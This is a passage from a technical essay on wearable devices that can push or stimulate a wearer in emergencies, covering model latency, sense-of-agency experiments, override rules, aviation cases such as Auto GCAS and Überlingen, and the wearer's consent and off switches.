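| Icy ground | How much evidence the slip detector needs | More false pushes on a shiny dry floor, or a late push on unrecognised ice | A tested range for the threshold, which never switches detection off |
| Road crossing | How early the device gives a cue about a car | Needless cues, or a late one at an unrecognised crossing | The car detector works everywhere, whatever the setting |
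| Wearer's stated aim | Which routine reminders to leave out | Silence after she has changed her mind | A stated aim never suppresses a collision cue |

In all three cases, only the fast controller, not the large model, can start a push, and it can do so only when its own sensors show that something is happening to the body. Under this rule, the mistaken instruction to brake would at most have changed a setting and could not have closed a cyclist's hand on the lever. The device should also switch settings only when the wearer is steady, and keep the old ones once a slip has begun.

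### Could one fast model do everything?

The case against dividing control between a large model and a small controller is that large models are getting faster, and the two layers can misinterpret each other's signals, as they did at the fence. A single model that assessed the ice, the traffic and the wearer's balance together might make better corrections than a controller with a few settings.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, give this view some support. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) takes 80 ms per pass on a powerful desktop graphics card. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) takes about 18 ms on a data-centre card, which is faster than any slip detector described earlier. It runs 55 passes a second, compared with 15 for the standard version of its baseline.

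Computers that a robot can carry are slower. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, a leading model of this type, takes about 1.4 seconds per pass on a Jetson Orin, a small onboard computer. The paper's method raises the control rate on that computer by up to 14.7 times compared with a plain implementation. Some of the gain comes from running the large part of the model once and reusing the result for several movements, so the robot's commands update more often than the model's interpretation of the scene.

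A system with a high control rate can therefore still react slowly. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm received 25 movements at a time and carried them out at 20 per second. With the fastest of four computing set-ups, the round trip to the model took 111 ms and the arm averaged 17.7 movements a second. But the arm requested new instructions only after finishing each batch, which took 1.25 seconds, long enough for a person to slip and hit the ground.

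Small delays matter even when the target moves slowly. In *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots handled objects moving at 0.1 metres per second. Adding 100 ms of model delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74% in another. In 100 ms, the object moves 1 cm, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m. Letting the robot keep moving while the model computes recovers some of the lost performance.

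Speed may well stop being the obstacle within a few years. Reliability is harder to establish, because the speed of these models has mostly been demonstrated on moving cups and bowls, and a robot arm that drops a cup can try again. Someone who takes 10,000 steps a day walks for about 5,000 seconds, during which a model running at 55 passes a second makes 275,000 decisions. If one decision in a million produced a wrong push, the wearer would have a false activation about every four days. If the model applied the force itself, the developer would also have to repeat the 900,000-step test described earlier after every update to the model. If the large model instead chooses settings for a small controller that applies the force, the developer can update the large model as often as necessary, provided that the controller has passed the test at every setting the model can choose.

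## Measuring how much control the wearer keeps when the device moves first

A controller that passes every safety test can still move the wearer before she has decided anything. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) describes a spectrum of such devices, from those that prompt the wearer to those that apply forces that are difficult or impossible to resist in the moment. To place a device on that spectrum, researchers can ask people how much control they felt over a movement or test whether they could prevent it.

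Most of the relevant experiments come from a few overlapping teams and use finger taps, which are harmless and easy to time. Participants sat at a desk waiting for a signal, so the figures don't transfer directly to someone losing their balance.

### Speeding up a tap

Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, looked for a way to make people react faster while still feeling that they had acted themselves. Twelve people rested one hand above a touchscreen and tapped with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. A single electrical pulse to a forearm muscle could produce the same tap. The pulse came at a random time between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after, and motors vibrated against the arm to hide the tingling of the current. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

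When the pulse coincided with the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 ms later, the average was 6.81, but a pulse that late saved no time. Between these two timings, the rating depended on how much earlier the tap came than the person's usual reaction. It averaged 5.13 when the pulse saved up to 80 ms and 1.89 when it saved 160 ms.

The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to everyone's data:

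A = 1 / (1 + exp(k(P − t₀)))

A is the sense of agency and P is the time gained in milliseconds. The constant k, 0.017 per millisecond, sets how steeply the curve falls, and t₀, 77.6 ms, is the gain at which A reaches one half. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make people feel more in control the earlier the current moved them. Its own data show the reverse.)

| Time gained, P | k(P − t₀) | Sense of agency, A |
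|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −1.32 | 0.79 |
| 80 ms | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 160 ms | 1.40 | 0.20 |

On the fitted curve, the wearer's feeling of control falls by 0.30 of the scale over the first 80 ms of gain and by 0.29 over the next 80 ms. The curve therefore doesn't show the dramatic drop that Kasahara and colleagues describe beyond 80 ms, the gain they recommend. At that gain, the wearer has lost half the feeling of control.

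Responses also varied widely around the average. At a gain of 80 ms, one participant's curve gives 0.83 and another's 0.61. Ratings for gains of up to 80 ms had a standard deviation of 2.16 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that people felt some taps were fully their own and others were not theirs. An average near the middle therefore doesn't mean a typical tap felt half voluntary.

The curve is still useful for deciding how early to act. Kasahara and colleagues apply it to an older device that helped people catch a falling pen. The device closed the hand 60 ms after the pen began to fall. An unaided person takes about 250 ms, and closing the hand at 200 ms would still have caught the pen. Waiting until then would reduce the time saved over an unaided person from 190 ms to 50 ms, but they estimate from the curve that it would raise the sense of agency from 0.18 to 0.65.

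An emergency device could likewise wait until the last useful moment to act, which would also give the detector more evidence and so reduce false activations. But the designer has to know when that moment is. Simple physics determines it for a falling pen, but for a slip it depends on the person, the floor and the joint that the device pushes.

### Feeling responsible for the machine's tap

In a second experiment, Kasahara and colleagues fixed the pulse at 160 ms after the target. They started from a typical reaction time of 280 ms, subtracted the intended gain of 80 ms and allowed 40 ms for the pulse to move the finger:

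280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms

Twelve new people tapped under four conditions. In one, they tried to tap and the pulse came at 160 ms. In another, they relaxed and let the same pulse move the finger. For comparison, some taps came with a tingle too weak to move the finger, and others with a pulse at the moment the target appeared.

People gave an average rating of 1.1 when they relaxed and 6.4 when they tapped with only the tingle. When they tried to tap and the pulse came at 160 ms, their ratings fell between these two and were significantly higher than with the earliest pulse, but their taps were not significantly faster than when they relaxed. The current seems to have set the moment of the tap, yet people still felt partly responsible for it. One participant from the first experiment said of the taps rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS."

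That feeling was partly right, since these people did mean to tap and would have done so a moment later. The researchers attribute the feeling to the roughly 200 ms people take to become aware of an intention. If a movement matches the intention and happens within that time, the person has little basis for telling whether they or the device caused it.

The speed-up in this second experiment was probably smaller than 80 ms. A pulse at the moment the target appeared produced a tap 17 ms later on average, so a pulse at 160 ms should produce a tap at about 177 ms. These volunteers had averaged 229 ms during practice. If both figures leave out the touchscreen's delay, the speed-up was about 50 ms.

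A later experiment also points to a smaller gain. In *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021) repeated the first study with 18 people and a touch sensor accurate to within 1 ms. They chose a gain of 40 ms, at which 15 of the 18 scored above the midpoint. Counting individual scores this way is a stricter test than averaging them, but the researchers attribute the smaller gain mainly to the better sensor.

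Seventeen of these people then trained with the stimulation for up to 60 taps and were tested again with the device off. They reacted about 8 ms faster than before if the pulse had come 40 ms ahead of their own tap during training. Training with a pulse at the moment of the signal produced a gain of about 4 ms, which could have been chance. The researchers conclude that preserving the sense of agency is key to the benefit, but the two gains did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens that conclusion.

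### When the person has a choice

Participants in the 2019 study could only tap. The researchers deliberately gave them no choice of action, to keep them from justifying a choice afterwards. In an emergency, a wearer may want to step left, step right or stand still, and a device that acts first can make a movement the wearer doesn't want.

In *Whose Touch is This?* (2022), Tajima, Nishida and colleagues asked 15 people questions with two possible answers, one for each hand. The questions showed colour words in clashing colours, such as "blue" in red letters, and people took about half a second to answer unaided. Stimulation made them tap either the right or the wrong answer at one of seven moments between 100 and 600 ms after the question appeared.

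When the stimulation moved the hand the person was about to use, the sense of agency changed gradually with timing, as in the earlier study. But at the same timing, people claimed more responsibility for right answers than for wrong ones. When the stimulation moved the other hand, their ratings split sharply and were high if they tapped first but low if the stimulation moved the hand first. These results suggest that a wearer may hardly notice a push that speeds up a step she is already taking, but will feel that the machine moved her if it pushes the other way.

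People's tendency to take credit for right answers complicates any trial of an emergency device. If wearers credit themselves when they stay upright and blame the device when they fall, ratings collected only after successful recoveries will overstate how much control wearers felt in general.

In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a device that acts only after the person initiates a movement. It uses electromyography to record the muscle's electrical activity through the skin, which begins some tens of milliseconds before the finger moves. Within about 0.3 ms of detecting this activity, the device stimulates the same muscle for 40 ms.

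Electrical stimulation can speed up a contraction that has already begun because it changes the order in which muscle fibres activate. A voluntary movement starts with small, slow fibres, which allow fine control. An electric current activates large, fast fibres at the same time, so force builds up sooner. The paper cites a measurement in which force followed electrical activity after 22.8 ms in voluntary contractions and 9.7 ms in stimulated ones.

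Twelve people first pressed a sensor whenever a green light came on. They took 175.3 ms with the device and 198.6 ms without it, so they were about 23 ms faster with it. The researchers then added a red light on half the trials to signal that the person must not press. They compared the muscle-triggered device with forced stimulation, which arrived on every trial, red or green.

With forced stimulation, people responded correctly on 50.4% of trials, or about 121 of 240. If all 120 green-light trials succeeded, people kept the finger still on only one of the 120 red-light trials. With the muscle-triggered device, they responded correctly on 89.2% of trials. On red-light trials, people rated their control at an average of 1.5 out of 7 with forced stimulation and 6.1 with the muscle-triggered device.

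Some people stopped trying. One described going "loose" because the stimulation was going to come anyway, and another stopped paying attention. Three people in the 2021 training study also said that very early stimulation reduced their motivation. A wearer who stops trying contributes less effort and judgement, which matters most when the device is wrong. Emergencies are much rarer than laboratory trials, but frequent false activations could also lead wearers to stop trying.

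### Measuring actual control

Because Myo Action had equal numbers of red and green lights, its accuracy figures can also show how far people's intentions determined what their fingers did:

actual control = share of green lights with a press − share of red lights with a press = 2 × accuracy − 1

A score of 1 means that the finger always did what the light required, and a score of 0 means that it pressed equally often whether or not the person was supposed to press. The score counts a person's own mistakes as lost control, so it slightly understates how much control a device allows. The table lists the score with the ratings and the time gained compared with practice trials.

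| | Forced stimulation | Muscle-triggered stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, green light (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Felt control, red light (1 to 7) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Actual control (0 to 1) | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Time gained on green lights | 26 ms | 16 ms |

Under forced stimulation, people rated their control at 3.5 when the light was green, although they had practically no power to prevent the press. Without the red-light trials, the device would have seemed to leave people partly in charge.

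The time gains in the table are less certain than the 23 ms gain from the simpler task. The practice trials always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

The muscle trigger is not fully reliable either. It made about 26 mistakes in 240 trials, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to false activation. If all of them happened on red lights, when the person was supposed to keep still, the device made the finger press in about a fifth of those trials. An earlier system that tried to detect the intention to move from brain waves had error rates of up to about 30%, according to the same paper. Detecting intention from muscle activity would be harder during walking, because leg muscles are active in every stride.

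### Why ratings cannot replace this test

People also say they made movements they did not make. Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen (2014), in *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling*, asked 12 adults to draw lines on a tablet without seeing their hand. When a computer generated the movement on the screen, people still reported a sense of agency in about half the trials.

People can misjudge whether they caused a movement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a review of work on intentional action, reports that electrical stimulation of one brain area can produce movements that patients identify as their own, while stimulation of another can make their own movements seem to come from outside.

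Some researchers measure control indirectly, without asking people how much of it they felt. When someone presses a switch and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were, an effect called intentional binding. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024), 48 people used a rotating clock hand to judge when the press and the tone happened. When a tone followed, a voluntary press seemed to happen 36 ms later, and a press produced by muscle stimulation seemed to happen 13 ms later.

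The first shift was statistically significant (p = 0.029) and the second just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0503), which is weak evidence that the two differ. The shift for voluntary presses also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 110 ms. The tone seemed to come earlier in every condition, even after only a tingle. Intentional binding may help to check the ratings of a large group, but it cannot show whether a particular wearer controlled a particular movement.

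Ratings from different experiments are also hard to compare. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, found lower ratings for muscle stimulation than the 2019 study had, even though they timed the pulse close to each person's own reaction. They explain that people judge each condition against the others they have just experienced, and that the 2019 conditions included stimulation with no effort at all, which made the well-timed pulse feel voluntary by contrast. *Primed Action* also cites a 2023 experiment in which people felt no control in half of the trials at a gain of about 40 ms, the value the training study had chosen to preserve the feeling of control. Requiring a device to score at least 5 out of 7 would therefore mean little unless every laboratory used the same comparison conditions.

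A feeling of control matters, since people may give up on a device that takes it away. But it doesn't show that the wearer could have done otherwise, and the park walks with thigh stimulation also left that question open. For an emergency device, the equivalent of a red light would be a trial in which the wearer has good reason to stay put or go the other way. The result to report is how often she manages to do so.

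### What waiting for the wearer costs

Myo Action's results strongly support letting the wearer's own muscles trigger the help. They do not show how much time this would lose in an emergency, because the researchers timed the forced stimulation to give a similar speed-up, delivering it on average 179 ms after the light. This allowed a fair comparison of how the two methods feel, but forced stimulation can act much sooner.

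In the 2019 study, a pulse at the moment the target appeared produced a tap after about 17 ms, compared with 175 ms for the muscle-triggered press in Myo Action. The equipment differed, so the gap of almost 160 ms is only a rough guide. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 m. Real devices would gain less from acting first, because they have to detect the danger. With a slip detector that needs 231 ms, the wearer's muscles will usually have responded before the device can act, so waiting for them adds no delay.

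A gentler way to help is to prepare the brain without moving the body. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes tested this in Primed Action by applying a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulse was too weak to make a muscle contract. The 12 participants rated their control much higher than with muscle stimulation, and not significantly lower than with a dummy pulse to another brain area. The effect on speed was not statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.097), though another analysis suggested a gain of about 8 ms. Even if the gain is real, a car at 50 km/h travels only about 11 cm in that time. The researchers have not tested the method on tasks that require a decision.

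In a slip, the first burst of muscle activity comes before the wearer has made any decision. Amplifying it might help her stay upright, but it might also drive her foot harder into an obstacle. The red and green lights in Myo Action tested a choice, but a device triggered by this early muscle activity can't preserve the wearer's choice because she hasn't made one yet.

The muscle trigger does not help someone who has not noticed the danger. Suppose a woman is standing in the road, reading her phone, as a car approaches from behind. She does not intend to move, so the device cannot detect the start of a step in her muscles. A cue could alert her, and the device might then speed up her step. But in the earlier example of a car 25 m away, she was 50 ms too late even with a cue. If the device sped up a step by as much as a finger press, it would save 23 ms, and she would still be 27 ms too late.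 If she had misjudged where the car was and started to step into its path, the same device would get her there sooner.

To save her, a device would have to move her based on its own sensors, against or without her intention. Tajima and colleagues accept this for accidents and recommend helping even when it reduces the person's sense of agency. Their experiment supports the prediction that she would feel overruled if the push conflicted with her own movement. It cannot show that the device would be right about the car, and if the device pushes a wearer by mistake, she has as little chance to refuse as the people facing the red light.

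## Setting rules for override, refusal and return of control

Nobody can decide in 1.8 seconds whether a device may move a woman against her own intention, so the designer has to choose the rule beforehand and the wearer has to know it before she goes out. The table lists the main options.

| Rule | Who decides if wearer and device disagree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Device only advises | The wearer | Too slow for a slip or a car 1.8 seconds away |
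| Device acts unless refused | The wearer, if she refuses in time | A distracted wearer doesn't refuse |
| Device acts only at the last moment | The wearer until then, the device afterwards | Somebody has to know when the last moment is |
| Device blends both commands | Neither | The average can be worse than either command |
| Device always prevails | The device | The wearer cannot stop a mistaken push |

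In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) use a similar scale for aircraft and spacecraft. A human in the loop approves every action, a human on the loop supervises while the machine acts, and a human out of the loop gives at most some guidance at the start. They consider approval more suitable when there is plenty of time between decisions, as there is in a fire. A wearer who slips is out of the loop whatever the designer intended, so she can refuse a push only in advance.

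Letting the device act unless the wearer refuses also takes time. In a fire, the device could announce that it will steer the wearer left in five seconds and wait for an objection. But in the car example, even waiting for a reaction before applying force took too long. Silence is hard to interpret too, because the wearer may agree, may not have heard or may have fainted.

### How blending can fail

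Blending looks like a fair compromise. The device calculates a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − a) × wearer + a × device

Here u is the resulting movement and a is the device's share of authority, from 0 to 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses this kind of formula to combine an operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program. It gives each side a weight of 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb.

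Suppose a woman is standing in the middle of the lane as the car approaches. She starts to move 1.5 m to the left, and the device calculates a move of 1.5 m to the right. Either would work, since she needs only 1.2 m to clear the car. Counting left as negative, equal weights give:

u = 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0

With equal weights, she stays where she is and the car hits her. Unequal weights don't help much. The formula simplifies to u = 3a − 1.5, so she gets clear only if one side has nearly all the authority (a is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9).

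Blending works better when the wearer's own movement and the device's correction are in the same direction. If she would move 0.9 m left and the device would move her 1.5 m left, equal weights give 1.2 m, which is just enough.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) acknowledges that two fixed commands may be impossible to blend. It makes both commands random instead, with each side assigning probabilities to the possible moves. In the example, the blend would be a 50% chance of going left and a 50% chance of going right. The device would never choose the middle, but half the time it would overrule a woman who was already moving to safety.

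A safety filter is better. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe filters that pass on the operator's command unchanged if it is safe and otherwise replace it, ideally with the closest safe command. A filter would leave the woman's 1.5 m move alone and extend a 0.9 m move to 1.2 m in the same direction. If she stood still, left and right would be equally close, so the designer would need a tie-breaking rule, such as moving her back the way she came.

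### The F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when the jet is about to hit the ground. It is meant for pilots who have passed out in a hard turn or lost their sense of which way is up. Older systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious.

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides from 2009, lists the design rules in order of priority:

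1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues report that ranking collision prevention last was critical to the system's acceptance, even though the system was built to prevent collisions. Under the first rule, the system may take over only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. It must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting part has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre. Under the second rule, the pilot can turn the system off or select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

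The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to level the wings and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a profile of the ground ahead, built from a stored map by taking the highest point in each band of distance. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot starts the recovery the instant the predicted path touches the profile.

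The designers also had to make sure a pilot who was awake would not find the recovery premature. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers measured the time left before even a full recovery would scrape the ground, and set the limit at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left is considered nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the "nuisance budget".

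In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit reports that the student woke during the recovery, was confused for about a second and then pulled up himself, in the same direction as the autopilot.

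By the time of that report, the system had saved four pilots. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives eight pilots and seven aircraft saved by 2019, and Hobbs and Li give 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by 2023. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, gave the same figures as minimums when it announced a contract to equip Israeli aircraft.

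This is strong evidence that a last-moment takeover can save lives, and no wearable device has a comparable record. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system activated needlessly. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* warns that premature activations and false alarms can disrupt a pilot's work and reduce trust in the system. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. By that standard, few people would keep using a slip detector that gave them a false push every day.

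Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. The pilots also liked the familiar recovery manoeuvre and the two arrowheads on the cockpit display that converge as a takeover approaches. The researchers caution that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them, but the researchers did not observe either behaviour. A wearer might similarly walk faster on ice, which would offset some of the protection.

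### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues spoken instructions but leaves the flying to the pilots. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their TCAS units instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

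The timeline comes from the German air accident investigators, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev starts to descend |
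| 34 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and then gives the wrong side for the other aircraft |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
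| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller's plan might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan might have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. Instead, the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended. Combining the plans kept the aircraft on a collision course, much as averaging left and right kept the woman in front of the car.

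The Tupolev crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew were not simply being careless. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and he did not know that maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert.

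In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would be too dangerous. In 2004, it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says these instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots.

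TCAS deserves precedence over a controller because the units in the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, which a controller giving an order to one crew cannot match. A wearable device usually has no such link to an approaching car, so it should not always outrank a person. The accident also shows that the order of precedence has to be clear beforehand. If a crossing guard shouts "stop" while the device signals "go", the wearer of a device with no link to the traffic should already know to follow the guard.

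### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

On an F-16, a computer can ignore the pilot's stick. No computer can disconnect the wearer's muscles:

torque at the joint = muscle torque + motor torque

If the wearer's muscles pull the leg backwards with 20 Nm and the motor pulls it forwards with 15 Nm, the leg moves weakly backwards with 5 Nm, although both commands were meant to produce a firm step. When the wearer and the device disagree, their forces therefore combine physically, even if the designer chose another rule.

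A device must be stronger than its wearer to prevail every time. In the hip experiment described earlier, the best torque was about 16% of the hip's maximum, which most healthy wearers could overpower if they had time to decide to. They have no time to decide in the first fifth of a second, although their reflexes may still oppose the motor. The device therefore has the most authority at the start of a push and loses it as the wearer gains time to decide.

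Opposing muscle activity in the first 200 ms should not count as refusal, because it is probably part of the body's balance response. If it continues beyond about half a second, it may well be deliberate, and the device should reduce its force. The muscle-stimulation system that helped people open windows and bottles already stops when the wearer moves the opposite way.

A wearer who has only read a leaflet will also probably do worse than a trained pilot at choosing which instruction to follow. All three pilots in the Tupolev's cockpit had completed TCAS training less than two years earlier, and they still followed the wrong instruction.

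The nuisance budget may also be hard to reproduce. Fighter pilots pull up early enough that the system has 1.5 seconds to act without annoying them, but pedestrians often stop right at the kerb. In the earlier example, the woman walking towards the road at 1.25 metres per second must begin to stop within 0.6 seconds, and an alert pedestrian might wait almost that long. Researchers could have people walk up to a simulated road and measure the time between when they begin to stop and the last moment they could. There may be almost no point at which a device could intervene late enough to avoid being a nuisance and early enough to work.

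Finally, no pilot in a normal flight wants to hit the ground, whereas a wearer may have a good reason to go towards danger.

### A parent runs into the road

A small child runs into the road and stops in the middle of the lane. Her mother, who is wearing a device that can apply force, runs after her. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 30 m away and will reach the child in 2.2 seconds.

The mother has to run 2 m, which takes 0.7 seconds at 3 metres per second. If picking up the child takes 0.3 seconds and carrying her 1.2 m out of the car's path takes another 0.6, they are clear after 1.6 seconds, with 0.6 seconds to spare.

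The closest-approach formula given earlier assumes people keep moving at the same speed. At first it predicts the mother will run straight across and the car will pass about 4 m behind her. When she stops beside the child, it predicts a direct hit. A device using the formula would try to push her out of the lane just as she bends to pick the child up. A more cautious device would treat her first step off the kerb as the error and hold her back.

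**The case for stopping her.** She may have misjudged the car's speed, which the device can measure. She is acting on impulse, and a failed rescue could kill two people instead of one. Let q be the chance that the rescue succeeds and d the chance that the child dies without it. If a failed rescue kills both and the mother is safe when the device stops her, the expected numbers of deaths are:

If she goes: 2 × (1 − q)

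If the device stops her: d

Attempting the rescue leads to fewer deaths on average when q, the chance that it succeeds, is greater than 1 − d/2, where d is the chance that the child dies without help. If the child would certainly die without help, the rescue needs a better than 50% chance of success. If the driver will probably brake, so that d is only 0.4, the rescue needs a better than 80% chance. Stopping the wearer can therefore save lives on average, but the device would have to estimate both chances in a fraction of a second, including whether a driver it cannot see has noticed the child.

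There are several reasons for the device to yield to the mother. She knows why she is running, and the device may not have detected the child. Even if its estimates were right, counting deaths wouldn't settle the matter, because people are entitled to risk their own lives for someone else. A parent might reasonably accept a 30% chance of success. If the device yields and the rescue fails, the outcome is the same as if she had worn no device, whereas if it wrongly holds her back, it prevents a rescue that would have worked. The first rule for the F-16 system, to do no harm, also favours yielding.

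The serious objection to a device that yields to every determined runner is that it also yields to a man sprinting for a bus without looking. His first steps may look just like those of someone who has looked and chosen to run.

The mother could decide in advance, calmly at home, whether the device may ever hold her back from a road. This respects her values better than a guess by the manufacturer. But she cannot foresee every case, such as one involving a neighbour's child or a dog, and she may change her mind. If her instruction applies only when a child is in danger, the device must also recognise the child in time. Many people will never change the default, so the manufacturer will still make the choice for them.

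By default, the device should yield to a healthy adult. If it grabbed her and waited half a second to see whether she resisted, it would use up nearly all of the 0.6 seconds to spare, so it should not apply force to someone already moving decisively into the road. It can still give a cue about the car, since a cue doesn't hold her back. The man running for his bus would get only that cue, which is a real drawback of this rule. A wearer who accepts more restraint, perhaps because she has seizures that make her wander, could choose a different setting in advance.

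### Employers, carers and remote operators

An employer might want a warehouse device to override the worker whenever a forklift approaches. The air force is also an employer, with far more power over its staff than a warehouse has, yet it lets F-16 pilots interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery and turn the system off. An employer could reasonably require staff to wear a device that gives cues near forklifts. Requiring them to accept corrective force is harder to justify, because someone who fears losing a job cannot freely refuse. Auto GCAS records every activation, and a wearable device should do the same so that engineers can find faults. Staff will be more willing to resist a wrong push if their manager cannot use those records to discipline them.

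Employers should not treat the device as a reason to remove barriers or staff. At Zurich, managers had for years tolerated one air traffic controller working alone at night while the other rested.

A carer may need more say when a wearer has dementia and cannot understand the risk of a road. Even then, the wearer should help choose the settings while she can, and the carer should use the least force that works. Pulling away from the device may be the only way she can still refuse. If she keeps pulling away, the carer should reconsider the settings rather than increase the force.

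Remote operators are poorly placed to make decisions in the last few seconds. The Zurich controller had only three aircraft to handle, but he missed the Boeing's message because another crew was calling on a different frequency. The BFU recommended radar displays that update at least every eight seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 111 m in that time. A video link to a wearer would be much faster, but the operator would still need time to understand the scene and react. Remote operators can help someone find a way out of a fire, but they should not be able to trigger a push. If the device starts a push by itself, it should automatically inform the operator. The BFU recommended a similar automatic link from TCAS to controllers.

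### Consent and the off switch

A wearer should try every type of correction in a safety harness, including a few false activations, before she agrees to it, because she can hardly consent to a push she has never felt. Lyons and colleagues found that seeing the system work was important to the test pilots' trust. The wearer should also be able to accept help with slips but refuse any force near roads.

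She should also be able to reduce the device's authority immediately, at any time and without giving a reason. Increasing it can take longer and include a confirmation while she is standing still, because a change made in a hurry could surprise her on the next staircase.

An off switch has to be easy to find by touch and usable with one hand. The wearer cannot press it fast enough to stop a slip correction, but can use it to prevent the next one. Turning the device off during a push should make the force fade quickly, since a joint that suddenly locks or goes slack could cause a fall. A cue-only mode gives an annoyed wearer an alternative to losing all protection, as the F-16's setting for low flying does for pilots.

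The device must also make clear when it isn't working. Auto GCAS alerts pilots when they are flying too slowly for an automatic recovery. The Zurich controller had no indication that his visual conflict alert wasn't working. If the battery is too low to produce a corrective force, the wearer needs to know before she steps onto the ice.

### Returning control

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to end a takeover. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, whereas a latched one keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS is latched, so it keeps control until the aircraft is on a safe path.

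Unlatched control can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a device takes hold when the predicted gap between the wearer and a car falls below 1 m and lets go when the gap exceeds 1 m. If the estimate wavers between 0.9 m and 1.1 m, the device could grab and release the wearer several times a second. Setting the release point at 1.5 m prevents this, but the device then holds the wearer for longer.

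For a slip, it is safer for the device to release control after a fixed time than when it judges that the wearer has recovered, because it may misjudge this. The force should fade towards the end of the push so that stopping does not upset the wearer's balance again. If the slip continues, the device should need new sensor evidence before pushing again, because the movement caused by the first push could look like another slip.

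For slower corrections, the device should signal when it starts and finishes, as Auto GCAS does. The student pilot who woke in a dive needed about a second to understand what was happening. A wearer steered away from a car may need at least as long, and she may instinctively step back to where she was. The device should therefore leave her standing somewhere safe, stop applying force, and let her take the next step herself.

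## Giving emergency advice that the wearer can still question

In a fire, the wearer usually has time to hear the device's advice and decide whether to follow it. But her authority to decide means little if she follows whatever advice she hears, and a well-known experiment suggests that many people would.

### The robot in the smoke

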